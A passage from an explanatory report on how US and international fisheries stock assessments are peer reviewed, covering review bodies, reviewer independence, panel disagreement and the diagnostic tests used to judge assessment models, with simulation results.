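An assessment that has passed peer review still needs the SSC's approval before a council can base a catch limit on it. The 2026 procedures leave most of this step to the councils, but a section of the December draft, SEDAR's *Standard Operating Policies and Procedures* (2025), describes the SSC's role. The SSC recommends whether the assessment is consistent with the best scientific information available, and decides whether the results are adequate for setting the overfishing limit (OFL) and the ABC. It is not supposed to repeat a completed external review.

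Reviewers could reasonably accept a model as sound science, and the SSC could still refuse to base a catch limit on its biomass estimate. This could happen if the model describes the rise and fall of a stock well but two defensible versions of it give very different estimates of current biomass. The SSC may also ask for more sensitivity runs, or for projections of the stock under other catch levels. If it finds an error large enough to change the action managers would have to take, the draft requires it to write a report covering the error, its likely effects and a timetable for correcting it.

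NOAA Fisheries considers the assessment, the peer review and the SSC's recommendation, then formally determines what counts as the best scientific information available. It also decides whether the stock is overfished or undergoing overfishing.

The two reviews can be months apart. The workshop for Gulf brown, white and pink shrimp took place in Tampa on 23–27 June 2025, and the SSC was due to consider the assessments in October, according to the Gulf Council's *Overview of SEDAR Steering Committee Meeting Outcomes* (2025). The SSC took them up at its meeting of 24–26 February 2026, eight months after the workshop, according to the Council's *Standing and Special Shrimp Scientific and Statistical Committee Meeting Summary* (2026).

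The two reviews partly overlap, because SSC members can sit on or chair the review panel. They bring knowledge of the region that a CIE reviewer from abroad may lack, but they may later have to judge a model they helped approve. When a project has no external review, the SSC does both reviews itself.

Sharks and other highly migratory species are an exception. The NOAA division that manages them has no SSC, so its own staff decide whether an assessment is adequate for management. The December draft required external peer review for all of these assessments, but the approved version leaves the level of review to be decided case by case. As a result, neither the peer review nor the decision on adequacy is guaranteed to involve scientists from outside the division.

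### Building the model without a panel

In 2025 the steering committee backed a change that allows the science centre to develop a model internally, without an assessment panel or public webinars. The centre explained its reasons to the Gulf Council's SSC that May in *A review of proposed changes to the SEDAR assessment process* (SEFSC, 2025). Projects were taking much longer, and the centre expected its resources to shrink. In its experience, the webinars seldom produced technical insights or involved stakeholders effectively, and organising them took time away from work on the model. The centre estimated that an age-structured assessment with few changes would take six to nine months, or longer with extra workshops or outside review.

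The centre argued that transparency is different from participation. Under its proposal, the public could still attend the data and review stages, and the SSC would receive progress reports and could comment on important modelling choices. The centre cited Gulf red grouper, for which it had presented major changes to the SSC and used the committee's comments before finishing the model. Its presentation gave no count of how often webinar advice had changed an assessment, so its low opinion of the webinars rests mainly on its own staff's experience.

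Its concern about resources proved justified. SEDAR (2026) reports that in February 2026 the centre had 163 staff, against 252 in its plan for 2025. It had eight fewer lead assessment scientists than planned, and had lost half its capacity to sample landed fish in port, mostly in the Gulf. It expected to hire two new assessment leads in 2026, who would be running their own assessments by late 2027 or early 2028. With so few analysts, every week spent preparing for a webinar delays the assessment of another stock. But a faster process cannot make up for the missing port samples, and reviewers may have to judge future models with less information about the age and size of the catch.

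The first plans contained more safeguards than the final rules. In September 2025, SEDAR (2025) expected cooperators to appoint a technical team of scientists and people with fishing experience. The analysts could consult this team while developing the model, and would include a record of these communications in the assessment report. One version in the December draft also required at least one public webinar on the team's recommendations.

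NOAA's lawyers objected to an appointed team that did not meet in public. If the councils appointed its members, all its meetings would need public notice, but the centre could contact people of its own choosing without giving notice. The committee dropped the appointed team. According to the Gulf Council's *Overview of SEDAR Steering Committee Meeting Outcomes* (2026), the cooperators considered it appropriate for the centre to contact individuals as needed and saw no need for the logistical burden of a formal team. The approved procedures omit the team, the public webinar and the record of communications, and they make the SSC briefing optional.

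This makes it harder for outsiders to learn which alternatives the analysts tried and why they rejected them. It may also weaken the later review. A review panel cannot conduct an alternative assessment, so if the analysts chose a poor model structure early, the panel may have to send the whole assessment back. An assessment panel could have raised the objection while there was still time to try another structure.

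The centre wanted to run the assessment stage internally for all SEDAR projects, but under the approved procedures the internal route is meant mainly for simple methods and rapid updates of models that have already passed review. Public assessment webinars remain available. Outside experts or the SSC must review every internal assessment before managers can use it.

Some assessments now take place entirely outside SEDAR, and at the July meeting the science centre reported general confusion about them. The committee agreed that terms such as "extra-SEDAR" and "update-lites" had added to the confusion. SEDAR promises public access to all workshops and activities it coordinates (*FAQs*, 2026), but that promise does not cover work the centre does on its own.

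A council can still ask for more review if it accepts the delay. A government shutdown had already delayed the Gulf king mackerel assessment to August 2026. In June the centre told the Gulf Council that it wanted to add catch and length data from Mexico, and the council requested a review workshop for the finished assessment. The assessment is now likely to be completed in mid-2027.

### How the other regions do it

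The five councils outside the southeast use four other systems. New England and the Mid-Atlantic share one. Since 2020 it has separated research-track assessments, which develop new methods, from management-track assessments, which supply the numbers for catch limits. An oversight panel examines the plan for each management-track assessment in advance and assigns one of three levels of review. The lightest skips the peer review panel, and the heaviest allows the largest changes to the model. In SEDAR, the cooperator and the assessment agency negotiate the level of review for each project. This gives them more flexibility, but it also makes it easier to choose a light review because they are short of time.

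On the West Coast, a Stock Assessment Review (STAR) panel usually works with the analysts for several days. The panel requests a set of model runs, discusses the results and asks for more. By the end of the meeting, the panel and the analysts try to agree on a base model, a more pessimistic version and a more optimistic one. The analysts then make a decision table showing how different levels of catch would affect the stock under each version, so managers can see how much they would lose by relying on the wrong one. In the invented example, the models with M = 0.2 and M = 0.4 could be two of the versions in such a table.

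The North Pacific council, which covers the waters off Alaska, relies on standing plan teams of scientists, mostly from federal and state agencies and universities. The groundfish teams usually consider proposed model changes in September and review the new assessments in November, and the SSC recommends the OFL and ABC for each stock in December. CIE reviewers examine selected assessments separately, and the analysts can use their suggestions in later years. The teams review the important models much more often than a SEDAR panel would, so they have more chances to catch a developing problem. But the council can receive advice based on a changed model that no outside reviewer has examined, and many of the regular reviewers are colleagues of the analysts.

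The Western Pacific council covers Hawaii and the US Pacific territories, where many stocks have little data. Its process, the Western Pacific Stock Assessment Review, normally uses a small panel of outside experts chaired by an SSC member. Analysts often have to assess several species together, as they do with seven deep-water species around Hawaii, so the panel has to consider whether the combined estimate could hide a decline in one species if the others increase.

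## How independent are the reviewers, and would another panel decide the same?

NOAA Fisheries produces many of the assessments used to set US catch limits and also approves the limits. Since 1998 it has used the Center for Independent Experts (CIE) to get outside reviewers, and a contractor chooses them.

### How the CIE works

NOAA Fisheries' *CIE Peer Reviews* describes the review procedure. Each request states the expertise needed and includes the terms of reference. The contractor selects the reviewers, often from outside the United States. They serve on panels or as desk reviewers, and each writes a separate report. A technical team at the CIE examines the reports, and NOAA staff check that the reviewers have addressed every term of reference. According to NOAA Fisheries' catalogue entry for *CIE Peer Reviews*, the agency has no role in selecting reviewers or approving the content of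 their reports.

The agency posts each reviewer's report online, on a page called *CIE Peer Review Reports*. Readers can therefore check whether any reviewer had doubts that the panel played down in its joint report.

*Comparison of Scientific Review Processes* (Michaels and Shivlani, 2011) sets out the standards for reviewers. A conflict of interest is any financial or other interest that significantly impairs a reviewer's objectivity or creates an unfair competitive advantage. It can come from investments, an employer, lobbying, advocacy, consulting work, grants or contracts. Reviewers must also be independent, meaning that they did not help produce the work under review. A retired academic who helped design the survey may have no financial interest in the catch limit but would still not be independent. The CIE also rotates its experts so that they don't review work they have reviewed before.

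The CIE produced 528 reports between 1999 and 2011, or about 40 a year. Some dealt with data, methods or protected species instead of a finished stock assessment. CIE reviewers took part in the reviews of the data, methods and final results for the red snapper assessment, which was influential and controversial. The CIE pays its reviewers an honorarium and covers their travel, so an external panel costs more than an internal one.

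NOAA doesn't choose the reviewers, but it has some influence over the review. It requests the review, specifies the expertise, supplies the questions and pays the contractor. Michaels and Shivlani judged the CIE's performance partly by surveys of client satisfaction, and the client is the agency whose science is under review. A contractor that wants to keep its contract may prefer reviewers whom the client finds easy to work with. The paper reports no such case, but Michaels worked in the NOAA office that manages the contract and Shivlani worked for the CIE.

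The standards offer some protection against narrow questions. The agency should fix the terms of reference before anyone selects the reviewers, and not change them during the review. The terms should also let reviewers evaluate the whole product, so that they can raise problems the specific questions don't cover.

Regional procedures still included the CIE in 2025 and 2026, despite the staff losses at NOAA Fisheries. In March 2025 the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) planned to include at least one CIE expert on its panels for sablefish and several rockfish stocks. Under SEDAR's *Review Components*, the CIE appoints reviewers for all three forms of external review.

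The northeast is also recruiting reviewers directly. In August 2026 the Northeast Region Coordinating Council, which coordinates assessments there, invited independent experts to apply to review management-track assessments (New England Fishery Management Council, *Northeast Region Coordinating Council Seeks Peer Reviewers*, 2026). Applicants send their CVs to the New England council rather than to a contractor. The notice gives no reason for the call, which may reflect a shortage of CIE reviewers or a wish for a larger pool. None of these documents gives the CIE's current budget or number of reviews, so they don't show whether the cuts have reduced its work.

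### Who chooses the reviewers elsewhere

*Patterns and practices in fisheries assessment peer review systems* compares the CIE with review systems in other countries and international commissions. Its information comes from representatives of those systems, who took part in a 2017 symposium and answered a follow-up questionnaire. Two of the researchers worked for the CIE and several for NOAA. The study is therefore more useful as a guide to the rules than as evidence of how well they work, and some rules may have changed since.

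| System | Who chooses the reviewers | Pay | Consensus | Who may attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CIE reviewers in SEDAR) | The contractor | Honorarium | Expected, but outside reviewers may give individual opinions | The public |
| Canada | The science secretariat's director and regional coordinator, with advisers | Outside reviewers only | Required, with a minority report in some cases | Reviewers by invitation; observers by application |
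| Australia (resource assessment groups) | The author of the assessment | Sitting fee for group members | Not required | Group members and observers, but not the public |
| New Zealand (working groups) | The ministry | Honorarium for external reviewers | Sought, but the chair can decide | Stakeholders can take part but must keep early papers confidential |
| ICES benchmarks | The Advisory Committee | Expenses only | Joint report, which may include individual opinions | Experts and stakeholders |
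| Antarctic commission (CCAMLR) | No separate selection; member states' representatives review the work | None | A priority, but a member can withhold it | Member states' representatives |
| Atlantic tuna commission (ICCAT), internal reviews | No separate selection; the species group reviews its own work | None | Required for the group's report | Group members, and observers who register and pay a fee |

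Most of these systems also use outside reviewers for some reviews. New Zealand holds three to five fully independent reviews a year, alongside more than fifteen by its working groups. Australia commissions one to three independent desk reviews, compared with seven to ten internal ones. About half of SEDAR's 14 to 20 reviews a year used external panels. The tuna commission pays for at least one independent review a year, and its scientists must consider the recommendations but need not follow them. The Antarctic commission brought in independent experts to examine its assessment methods in 2006 and 2018.

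In Australia's internal reviews, the assessment's author chooses the reviewers, which looks like the weakest safeguard in the table. Other rules partly compensate for this. The chair must be independent of the fishery and cannot work for an affiliated government agency. Members state their conflicts of interest for each agenda item at the start of a meeting. A member with a conflict then leaves the room while the group decides whether they can be present for the discussion or the advice.

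New Zealand also lets people with a stake in the fishery take part, which gives the group more local knowledge and may make fishermen more willing to accept the result. It relies on a strong chair to stop these participants from steering the science towards the catch limit they want. The chair has to recognise when a technical objection is really an argument about catches, and the ministry itself regards the role as very demanding.

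Canada controls attendance more closely. Under the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *Policy on observers in science peer review meetings*, observers must normally apply at least 30 days ahead and agree to a code of conduct. Access became an issue in early 2026, when the fisheries minister ordered a last-minute assessment of Atlantic mackerel in a year when none was due. A joint letter, the Ecology Action Centre's *Atlantic Mackerel Stock Assessment Clarifications* (2026), asked the department to confirm that it would follow the usual procedures and keep the assessment open to external scientists and peer review. The letter shows that outsiders felt they could not count on access, though it isn't evidence that officials planned a closed meeting.

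### What outside reviewers may miss

A stricter conflict-of-interest rule leaves fewer potential reviewers. Stock assessment is a small field, and many of its most capable scientists work for fisheries agencies. Scientists employed by the fishing industry have their own conflicts, and academics may prefer to do research. Panel members also need some tact, since they have to criticise the model without antagonising the people who built it.

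Agencies can widen the pool by recruiting abroad, as the CIE does. A foreign reviewer is less likely to have ties to the agency or the fleet, but may not know, for example, that a port changed its sampling methods or that boats moved to deeper water. Either change could distort the data without showing clearly in the model's fit. Fishermen may also distrust a verdict from people who don't know the fishery. A mix of local and external experts therefore seems better, although some of the local information may be biased or technically weak.

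The most qualified reviewers for international commissions tend to come from the most developed countries, and less developed members of the tuna commission may suspect them of bias against their interests. Even a scientist with no stake in the catch may seem biased to a government that is competing with the scientist's home country for quota. This suspicion affects how willing members are to fund independent reviews.

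Outside reviewers can also be wrong. A poor review may force analysts to spend time answering trivial or unfounded criticism, especially if the two sides never meet. New Zealand has a formal process for settling such disagreements. Reviewers, in turn, complain that agencies ignore sound recommendations and the next panel finds the same fault again. It helps if an agency has to record its response to each recommendation, because the freedom to reject bad advice also lets it reject advice that is merely inconvenient.

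### Does ICES review itself?

The Shetland Fishermen's Association and the Scottish White Fish Producers' Association argued in Fishing News that ICES advice gets no independent peer review, because the Advisory Committee is too close to the process that produces it. They said governments normally look for confirmation of scientific advice, yet almost all the advice on Scottish fish stocks comes from ICES. Government scientists from a few national institutes do nearly all the research and assessment.

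The associations' main practical example was northeast Atlantic mackerel. ICES advised a catch of 857,000 tonnes for 2017, 550,000 tonnes for 2018 and 318,000 tonnes for 2019. After reviewing the model and adjusting the influence of one data source, it raised the 2019 figure to 770,000 tonnes and advised 922,000 tonnes for 2020. The associations thought that following such advice exactly would have been absurd, since crews were not seeing anything like the decline the model estimated.

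Mackerel is a serious example, but its model had been reviewed in a full benchmark in early 2017, only about two years before the correction. This suggests that a major weakness can get through even a recent benchmark, and a more independent panel might have missed it too.

The associations' haddock example is stronger evidence for a second analysis. An error in the code used for the 2015 assessment went unnoticed until an inter-benchmark in 2016. The advice for 2017 then changed from a 30% increase in catches to a 45% cut. A separate team that wrote its own code would have had a good chance of finding the error, because the two sets of results would not have matched.

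The first of the associations' two proposals was a Fisheries Advice Panel that would label ICES advice on each stock "credible" or "unreliable", to give the minister an accepted reason to depart from it. Its members would be scientists not directly involved in ICES, a few working fishers and other people with independent expertise. It would exclude stakeholders who merely repeated that ICES advice was sacrosanct. Fishers whose income depends on the quota would have a conflict of interest under the CIE's rules, and excluding ICES's defenders in advance would make it hard for the panel to look impartial. If the panel labelled advice "unreliable", the minister would still have no replacement estimate.

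Their second proposal was a new institute or network that would build its own models for a few important stocks from the data ICES uses. This would test the modelling choices behind the catch advice, but it would not reveal errors in the shared data. It would also need more assessment scientists, who are already scarce.

ICES benchmarks have external reviewers, but how external they are has been less clear. The 2020 comparison said that ICES drew them from within its own system, although they had to come from another region or discipline and could not be involved in the subject under review. ICES's more recent guidelines call for reviewers from outside its community. Even under the older arrangement, the claim that ICES had no independent review was too sweeping for benchmarks. It fits the yearly updates better, because the expert groups review those themselves.

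*External Review of the Norwegian Institute of Marine Research Stock Assessment Processes* (2020) gives ICES some support. Karp, Ianelli and colleagues found that the institute's models were generally appropriate and that ICES benchmarks provided peer review of its methods. But they could not get an overview of when the latest benchmarks had taken place or when the next ones were due. They called for regular, published schedules and thought capelin was due for a benchmark. ICES now publishes a schedule.

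Karp and colleagues relied on presentations by the institute's scientists and assumed that the stocks they heard about were representative of the rest. They did not rebuild the assessments or check ICES's catch advice independently, so their report answers only part of the Scottish complaint.

### Would another panel decide the same?

Independent reviewers can still disagree. Punt and co-authors (2020), who studied rejected assessments, expect that two panels could reach different verdicts on the same assessment. Their examples include Hawaii's Deep 7 bottomfish, a group of six snappers and a grouper that managers treat as one stock. A panel rejected an assessment of these fish because of concerns about data that an earlier panel had accepted, and a later panel accepted the data again.

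The case shows how much may depend on a panel's tolerance for poor data. The assessment relies heavily on fishermen's catch reports, and no statistical test can determine how much error in such reports is too much. But the case isn't a controlled experiment, since analysts can treat the same data differently in successive assessments and later reviewers can learn from earlier criticism.

The table shows how often two panels examining the same model might disagree by chance, with one accepting it and the other rejecting it. The calculation assumes that agencies draw reviewers at random from a large pool, that each reviewer decides independently, and that the majority decides for the panel.

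| Invented example | 10% of the pool would reject the model | 40% of the pool would reject the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two panels of three | 5% | 46% |
| Two panels of five | 2% | 43% |
| Two panels of three with one member in common | 5% | 35% |

If three reviewers decide by majority vote and each independently has a 40% chance of rejecting the model, the panel rejects it with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%. The chance that two such panels disagree is 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 46%. Panels would rarely disagree about a model that nearly every reviewer likes, but for a borderline model the chance of disagreement may be close to 50%, and adding two reviewers to each panel barely reduces it.

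Real panels usually discuss a model until they reach consensus, so the true figures could be higher or lower. One persuasive reviewer may bring the others round, which makes the result depend more on who is on the panel. A good discussion may instead expose an error that all reasonable reviewers would want corrected. The CIE's published reports could help measure part of this variation, because they often contain several experts' separate judgments of the same assessment.

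One remedy is to have the same reviewer serve on several panels. In the example, this reduces disagreement about the borderline model more than enlarging the panels does. It makes almost no difference for the model that only 10% of reviewers would reject, for which larger panels work better. A shared reviewer's mistakes and prejudices also affect more decisions. The Pacific council's panels have similar continuity because some of their members come from the groundfish subcommittee of the council's scientific committee, while others come from outside.

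The International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC), which manages halibut for Canada and the United States, has a standing Scientific Review Board that meets repeatedly. IPHC's *Report of the SRB026* (2025) covers the stock's biology, the assessment, simulation tests of management rules and the monitoring programme. New Zealand's working groups and Australia's assessment groups also have continuing memberships. Members of standing panels can remember why they accepted a data source three years ago and ask what has changed. They may also become attached to a model they have approved several times, a risk the CIE tries to avoid by rotating its experts. Michaels and Shivlani recommend rotation for standing panels too, but accept that an agency may have to reuse a reviewer when few people have the right expertise.

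Agencies can also group similar stocks for review, as ICES did with its workshop on stocks assessed using Stock Synthesis. One set of reviewers can then apply the same standard to all of them. The next workshop may use a different standard, so the reviewers still need to explain why they accepted or rejected each model.

Under a management procedure, managers agree in advance on the data and the formula that will set the catch limit, and scientists test the whole procedure by simulation before anyone uses it. After an intensive review, the procedure typically runs for about five years with little further checking, so panels have fewer chances to contradict each other, but the first panel's judgment matters more. Australia has not always repeated the simulations when managers changed a harvest strategy. Each change may have been too small to justify repeating them, but several together could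 leave a fishery under a rule that nobody had properly tested.

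## What do reviewers test a model for?

Two panels are more likely to reach the same verdict if they look at the same evidence, and fisheries scientists have gone some way towards a standard set of tests. *A cookbook for using model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments* (Carvalho, Winker and colleagues, 2021) groups the tests under convergence, fit to the data, consistency and prediction, and applies them to assessments of shortfin mako shark in the North Atlantic and Pacific hake off the United States and Canada. SEDAR has circulated the cookbook among its review documents, along with a follow-up, *Good practices, trade-offs, and precautions for model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments* (Kapur, Ducharme-Barth and colleagues, 2025), which uses simulations to check how well such tests work.

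Reviewers test for signs that a model is faulty. They can't compare its biomass estimate with the true biomass, which nobody knows, so a model can pass every test and still be wrong.

### Convergence

Reviewers first check for convergence, meaning that the fitting software found the parameter values that minimize the model's negative log-likelihood. This measure of misfit falls as the fit improves. The later tests mean little if the software did not reach the lowest point.

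Analysts check that the gradient, the slope of the misfit at the final parameter values, is close to zero, as it should be at the lowest point. A common limit is 0.0001, although Carvalho and colleagues have had sound results with larger gradients. The slope can also be close to zero on a flat stretch, so analysts examine the Hessian matrix, which describes how the misfit curves in each direction. If the misfit curves upwards in every direction, the software can calculate standard errors from the matrix. Otherwise, the data may not be enough to separate the effects of two parameters, such as natural mortality and selectivity. A correlation above 0.95 between two parameters, or a parameter stuck at the edge of its permitted range, suggests a similar problem.

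The search may also stop at one solution when a better one exists elsewhere. To check for this, analysts restart it many times from varied starting values, a procedure called jittering. For hake, 196 of 200 restarts returned to the original solution, and the other four ended with a worse fit. For mako, 131 of 200 restarts failed to converge. None of the others found a better fit, so the test gave no reason to reject the solution, but the search clearly depended on where it started. Jittering does not test whether the model's assumptions are right, because a model with the wrong natural mortality can still converge without difficulty.

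### Fit to the data

A residual is the difference between an observation and the model's prediction. Reviewers plot the residuals for each data source and look for values larger than sampling error would explain and long runs on the same side of zero. If the model predicts too few fish in the survey for eight years in a row, something the model treats as constant has probably changed.

The runs test measures such patterns. A run is an unbroken series of residuals with the same sign. Suppose a survey has ten years of residuals, five positive followed by five negative. That makes two runs, while a random order would give six on average. Only 2 of the 252 possible orders have only two runs, a probability of 0.8%. Analysts usually fail a data series if the test's p-value is below 5%.

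The mako model was fitted to ten series of catch rates and average lengths. One series, the average length of fish in one fishery, failed its test, with a string of positive residuals between 2002 and 2011. This could be a real fault, but ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time even if the model were correct. Reviewers have to consider which series failed and how much it influences the biomass estimate.

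A good fit is also easy to produce artificially. *Validation of alternative stock assessment hypotheses*, a study of the same mako stock, points out that analysts can remove patterns in the residuals by adding more parameters than the data justify. In the first section's invented example, both values of natural mortality (M) fitted the data perfectly.

### Do the data sources agree?

A likelihood profile shows how strongly the data support one value of a parameter over another. The analyst fixes the parameter at a series of values, refits the other parameters each time and records the negative log-likelihood, which measures misfit. Values that keep it less than 1.92 units above its minimum form a 95% confidence interval. The figure is half of 3.84, the 5% cut-off of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because the test compares twice the difference in log-likelihood.

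The analyst can also draw a separate profile for each data source. In the invented example below, each column shows the rise from its own lowest point, so the last column is not the sum of the other two.

| Invented example: fixed value of M | Rise for the age samples | Rise for the survey | Rise for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 6.25 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0 |
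| 0.30 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 6.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 12 | 0 | 9 |

Together the data give a best estimate of 0.25 for M, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.32. The age samples alone give 0.12 to 0.28 and the survey alone gives 0.26 to 0.54, so the two intervals barely overlap, yet the combined interval is narrower than either. A reviewer who saw only the combined result would think M was well estimated, when it is a compromise between two conflicting sources.

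Data sources can conflict because of chance in the sampling, a wrong assumption about how the data relate to the stock (for example, about selectivity), or a wrong assumption about the stock itself. Analysts often respond by giving one source less weight. This makes the conflict less visible, but it doesn't correct any wrong assumption that caused it.

To examine the overall size of the stock, analysts usually profile unfished recruitment, the number of young fish that would join the stock each year without fishing. In the mako assessment, the length samples pointed to a much higher value than the catch rates did, and two of the catch-rate series conflicted with each other. Such conflicts don't prove that a model is bad, because Kapur and colleagues found some disagreement between age and length data even in simulated assessments where every assumption was correct. They concluded that profiles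 are useful for finding conflicts but would not alert an analyst to a wrong assumption.

A related test reduces the model to an age-structured production model. The analyst fixes selectivity at the values from the full model, removes the age and length samples, and assumes that recruitment follows its average relationship with the spawning stock. If this simple version gives much the same biomass as the full one, the catches explain the rise and fall of the abundance index, so the index carries information about how many fish there are. A large difference may mean that an assumption, such as the natural mortality rate (M), is wrong, or that the stock depends mainly on a few large year classes, as hake does. The simple version cannot reproduce those year classes because it assumes average recruitment.

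### Sensitivity runs and biological plausibility

The ICES benchmark tested three survival rates for discarded plaice in sensitivity runs. Analysts can also leave out a data source to see how much the results depend on it. Reviewers should worry when a change they would all consider reasonable greatly alters the catch limit, as doubling M did in the invented example. A sensitivity run shows how much the choice of value affects the result, but not which value is right.

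Panels usually see assumptions changed one at a time, which can understate the uncertainty. In simulations by Kapur and colleagues, the error in estimated depletion (current biomass as a share of unfished biomass) grew with the number of wrong assumptions. A panel that doubts both M and selectivity should ask for at least one run that changes both.

Reviewers also ask whether the results make sense for the species. Without fishing, about one fish in 150 survives for 25 years if the natural mortality rate, M, is 0.2 per year, but only one in 22,000 does if M is 0.4. If the port samples regularly include fish of that age, the higher value is hard to believe, however well the model fits. Reviewers can similarly check growth, the history of the fishery and the estimated year classes. A steady trend in recruitment that the spawning stock doesn't explain may be real, or the software may have adjusted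 the year classes to make up for an error elsewhere in the model.

Kapur and colleagues put plausibility first in their list of good practices, ahead of convergence. Checking plausibility catches errors that no statistic would, but it relies on what reviewers already believe, so a real change in the stock can look implausible to someone who has studied it for twenty years. Analysts may also overreact to criticism by adding realistic detail that the data can't support.

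### The bridge from the old model

When a benchmark replaces the approved model, the new biomass estimate may be very different even if the fish population has hardly changed. Analysts explain the difference with a bridge. They start from the approved model, make one change at a time and plot the biomass after each step. The steps might be new software, corrected catches, extra years of data and then a different selectivity curve. Reviewers can then focus on the steps that cause large jumps. A jump after a supposedly minor software upgrade, for example, may come from a coding error.

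The order of the steps affects how much each change appears to matter. Suppose the old model estimates 50,000 tonnes. Changing M alone raises this to 60,000, changing selectivity alone raises it to 55,000, and changing both raises it to 75,000. Changing selectivity appears to add 15,000 tonnes if the analyst changes M first, but only 5,000 if selectivity comes first. Reviewers can ask for the steps in another order when two changes are likely to interact.

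A bridge explains why two models differ, which managers and fishermen will want to know, but it provides no evidence that the new model is better. A panel may accept a series of small, reasonable steps without asking whether the final result is believable.

### The retrospective pattern

For a retrospective analysis, the analyst removes the latest year of data, refits the model and compares the estimate for the last remaining year with the full model's estimate for that year. After repeating this, usually for five years, the analyst averages the relative differences. The result is Mohn's rho:

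rho = (1/h) · Σ (B_short − B_full) / B_full

Here h is the number of shortened data sets, B_short is the biomass estimate from each one, and B_full is the estimate for the same year from all the data. If the five differences are 0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.30, rho is their average, 0.20. This means the model's first estimate of biomass was on average 20% higher than its later one, so catch limits based on it would have been too high if the later estimates are right.

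Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that rho values for biomass are undesirable outside −0.15 to 0.20 for long-lived species and outside −0.22 to 0.30 for short-lived ones. The example is therefore on the limit for a long-lived fish. Rho was 0.06 for mako and −0.04 for hake. According to Carvalho and colleagues, European reviewers often treat this test as the main reason to accept or reject a model. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, and a model that is wrong by the same amount every year has no retrospective pattern.

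### Predicting data that the analysts held back

A hindcast compares the model with observations, whereas the retrospective test compares the model with itself. To predict the 2021 survey index, for example, the analyst removes all data from 2021 onwards, refits the model, and projects the stock forward one year using the actual catch. The analyst then compares the predicted index with the real one, and repeats the exercise for 2022 and later years.

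*Validation of stock assessment methods* (Kell, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses hindcasts to compare models of yellowfin tuna in the Indian Ocean. A hindcast checks a model's predictions against observed survey results, whereas a retrospective analysis compares one biomass estimate with another. A hindcast can also expose overfitting that residual plots would miss, because a model with many unnecessary parameters may fit past data closely and then predict badly.

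Analysts need some standard for a good prediction. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares the model with a naive forecast, which is that next year's observation will equal this year's:

MASE = Σ |forecast − observation| / Σ |observation − previous observation|

Both sums cover the same held-out years. A value of 1 means the model did no better than the naive forecast, and 0.5 means its average error was half as large. In this invented example, the survey index was 80 in 2020.

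| Year | Survey index | Model's forecast | Model's error | Naive forecast | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 92 | 86 | 6 | 80 | 12 |
| 2022 | 84 | 91 | 7 | 92 | 8 |
| 2023 | 100 | 91 | 9 | 84 | 16 |
| 2024 | 90 | 96 | 6 | 100 | 10 |
| 2025 | 104 | 96 | 8 | 90 | 14 |
| Total | | | 36 | | 60 |

MASE is 36/60, or 0.60, so the model's errors were 40% smaller than those of the naive forecast. The cookbook uses logarithms of the index instead of the raw values, but the comparison is the same.

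In the mako assessment, all five catch-rate series used in the fit scored below 1. The model's average error was 0.09 for one series and 0.13 for another, yet the series with the larger error got the better score, 0.76 against 0.89. The first series hardly changed from year to year, so the naive forecast was difficult to beat. A model can therefore fail this test on a stable stock with a precise survey, even when its predictions are close.

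Short series are another problem. The score for average length in one mako fishery was 3.27, but only two of the observations fell in the test period. The hake model scored 0.36 for the average age of fish in the survey, 0.63 for the average age in the catch, and 1.07 for the survey's abundance index. The index score is based on four surveys. A reviewer could reasonably accept the hake model because its biomass estimate depends mostly on the age data, which the model predicted well.

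Even a long record of good forecasts can leave the size of the stock uncertain. In the invented example from the first section, the latest survey caught 40 fish per haul. If the fleet catches 5 million fish the next year, the model with M at 0.2 and the model with M at 0.4 both predict that the survey will fall to 20. They would get identical scores even though their biomass estimates differ by two thirds. If fishing stopped, their forecasts would be 33 and 27. Reviewers can tell the models apart only if fishing changes, and with a random error of 20% in the survey, a single year would not be enough.

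### How often do the tests catch a wrong model?

Scientists can answer this by simulation, because they know the truth about a stock they invented. Carvalho, Punt and colleagues (2017), in *Can diagnostic tests help identify model misspecification in integrated stock assessments?*, started from an assessment of striped marlin in the North Pacific. They treated its estimates as the truth, generated 100 artificial data sets and fitted five models to each. One model was correct, and each of the other four had a single fault. The faults included a wrong value for steepness, which describes how well recruitment holds up when the spawning stock is low. The table gives the percentage of models that each test flagged as faulty.

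| Test | Correct model | Wrong selectivity | Wrong steepness | Wrong natural mortality | Wrong data weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of residuals | 5 | 79 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Runs test | 6 | 51 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Production model | 4 | 9 | 86 | 87 | 4 |
| Retrospective analysis | 0 | 11–12 | 15 | 11–12 | 0 |
| Likelihood profile | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | – |
| At least one test | 7 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 9 |
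| At least two tests | 4 | 43 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The residuals were good at detecting wrong selectivity and the production model at detecting wrong steepness or mortality, so neither could replace the other. Retrospective analysis, on which European reviewers rely heavily, missed at least 85% of the faulty models, partly because nothing in the simulated stock changed over time in a way the models ignored. Such changes are a main cause of retrospective patterns. The tests also missed most models with the wrong data weights, but that fault hardly affected the biomass estimates.

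The bottom rows show that all the tests together caught about nine in ten of the models with a serious fault and wrongly failed 7% of the correct ones, but that false-alarm rate is probably too low. The study counts a model as failing the runs test if any of its eleven data series fails, yet the 6% reported for the correct model is the highest rate for any single series. If the series failed independently, about 40% of correct models would fail at least one. If half the models brought to review are faulty and the tests detect 90% of those, raising the false-alarm rate from 7% to 40% would lower the share of failed models that are really faulty from 93% to 69%.

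Kapur and colleagues ran a larger experiment and got less encouraging results. They simulated a stock with biology based partly on Pacific cod, under light and heavy fishing and three levels of recruitment variation. They fitted 16 models to each of the 96 artificial data sets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect growth, M, steepness and selectivity. Of the 1,536 fits, 82% converged. The table compares the correct models with those that had all four errors, and the ranges cover the six combinations of fishing and recruitment variation.

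| Test | Correct models that passed | Models with four errors that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 100% | 50–100% |
| Mohn's rho for biomass | 75–100% | 81–100% |
| Runs test, survey index | 94–100% | 94–100% |
| Runs test, ages in the survey | 81–100% | 55–89% |
| Hindcast, survey index | 50–75% | 38–75% |
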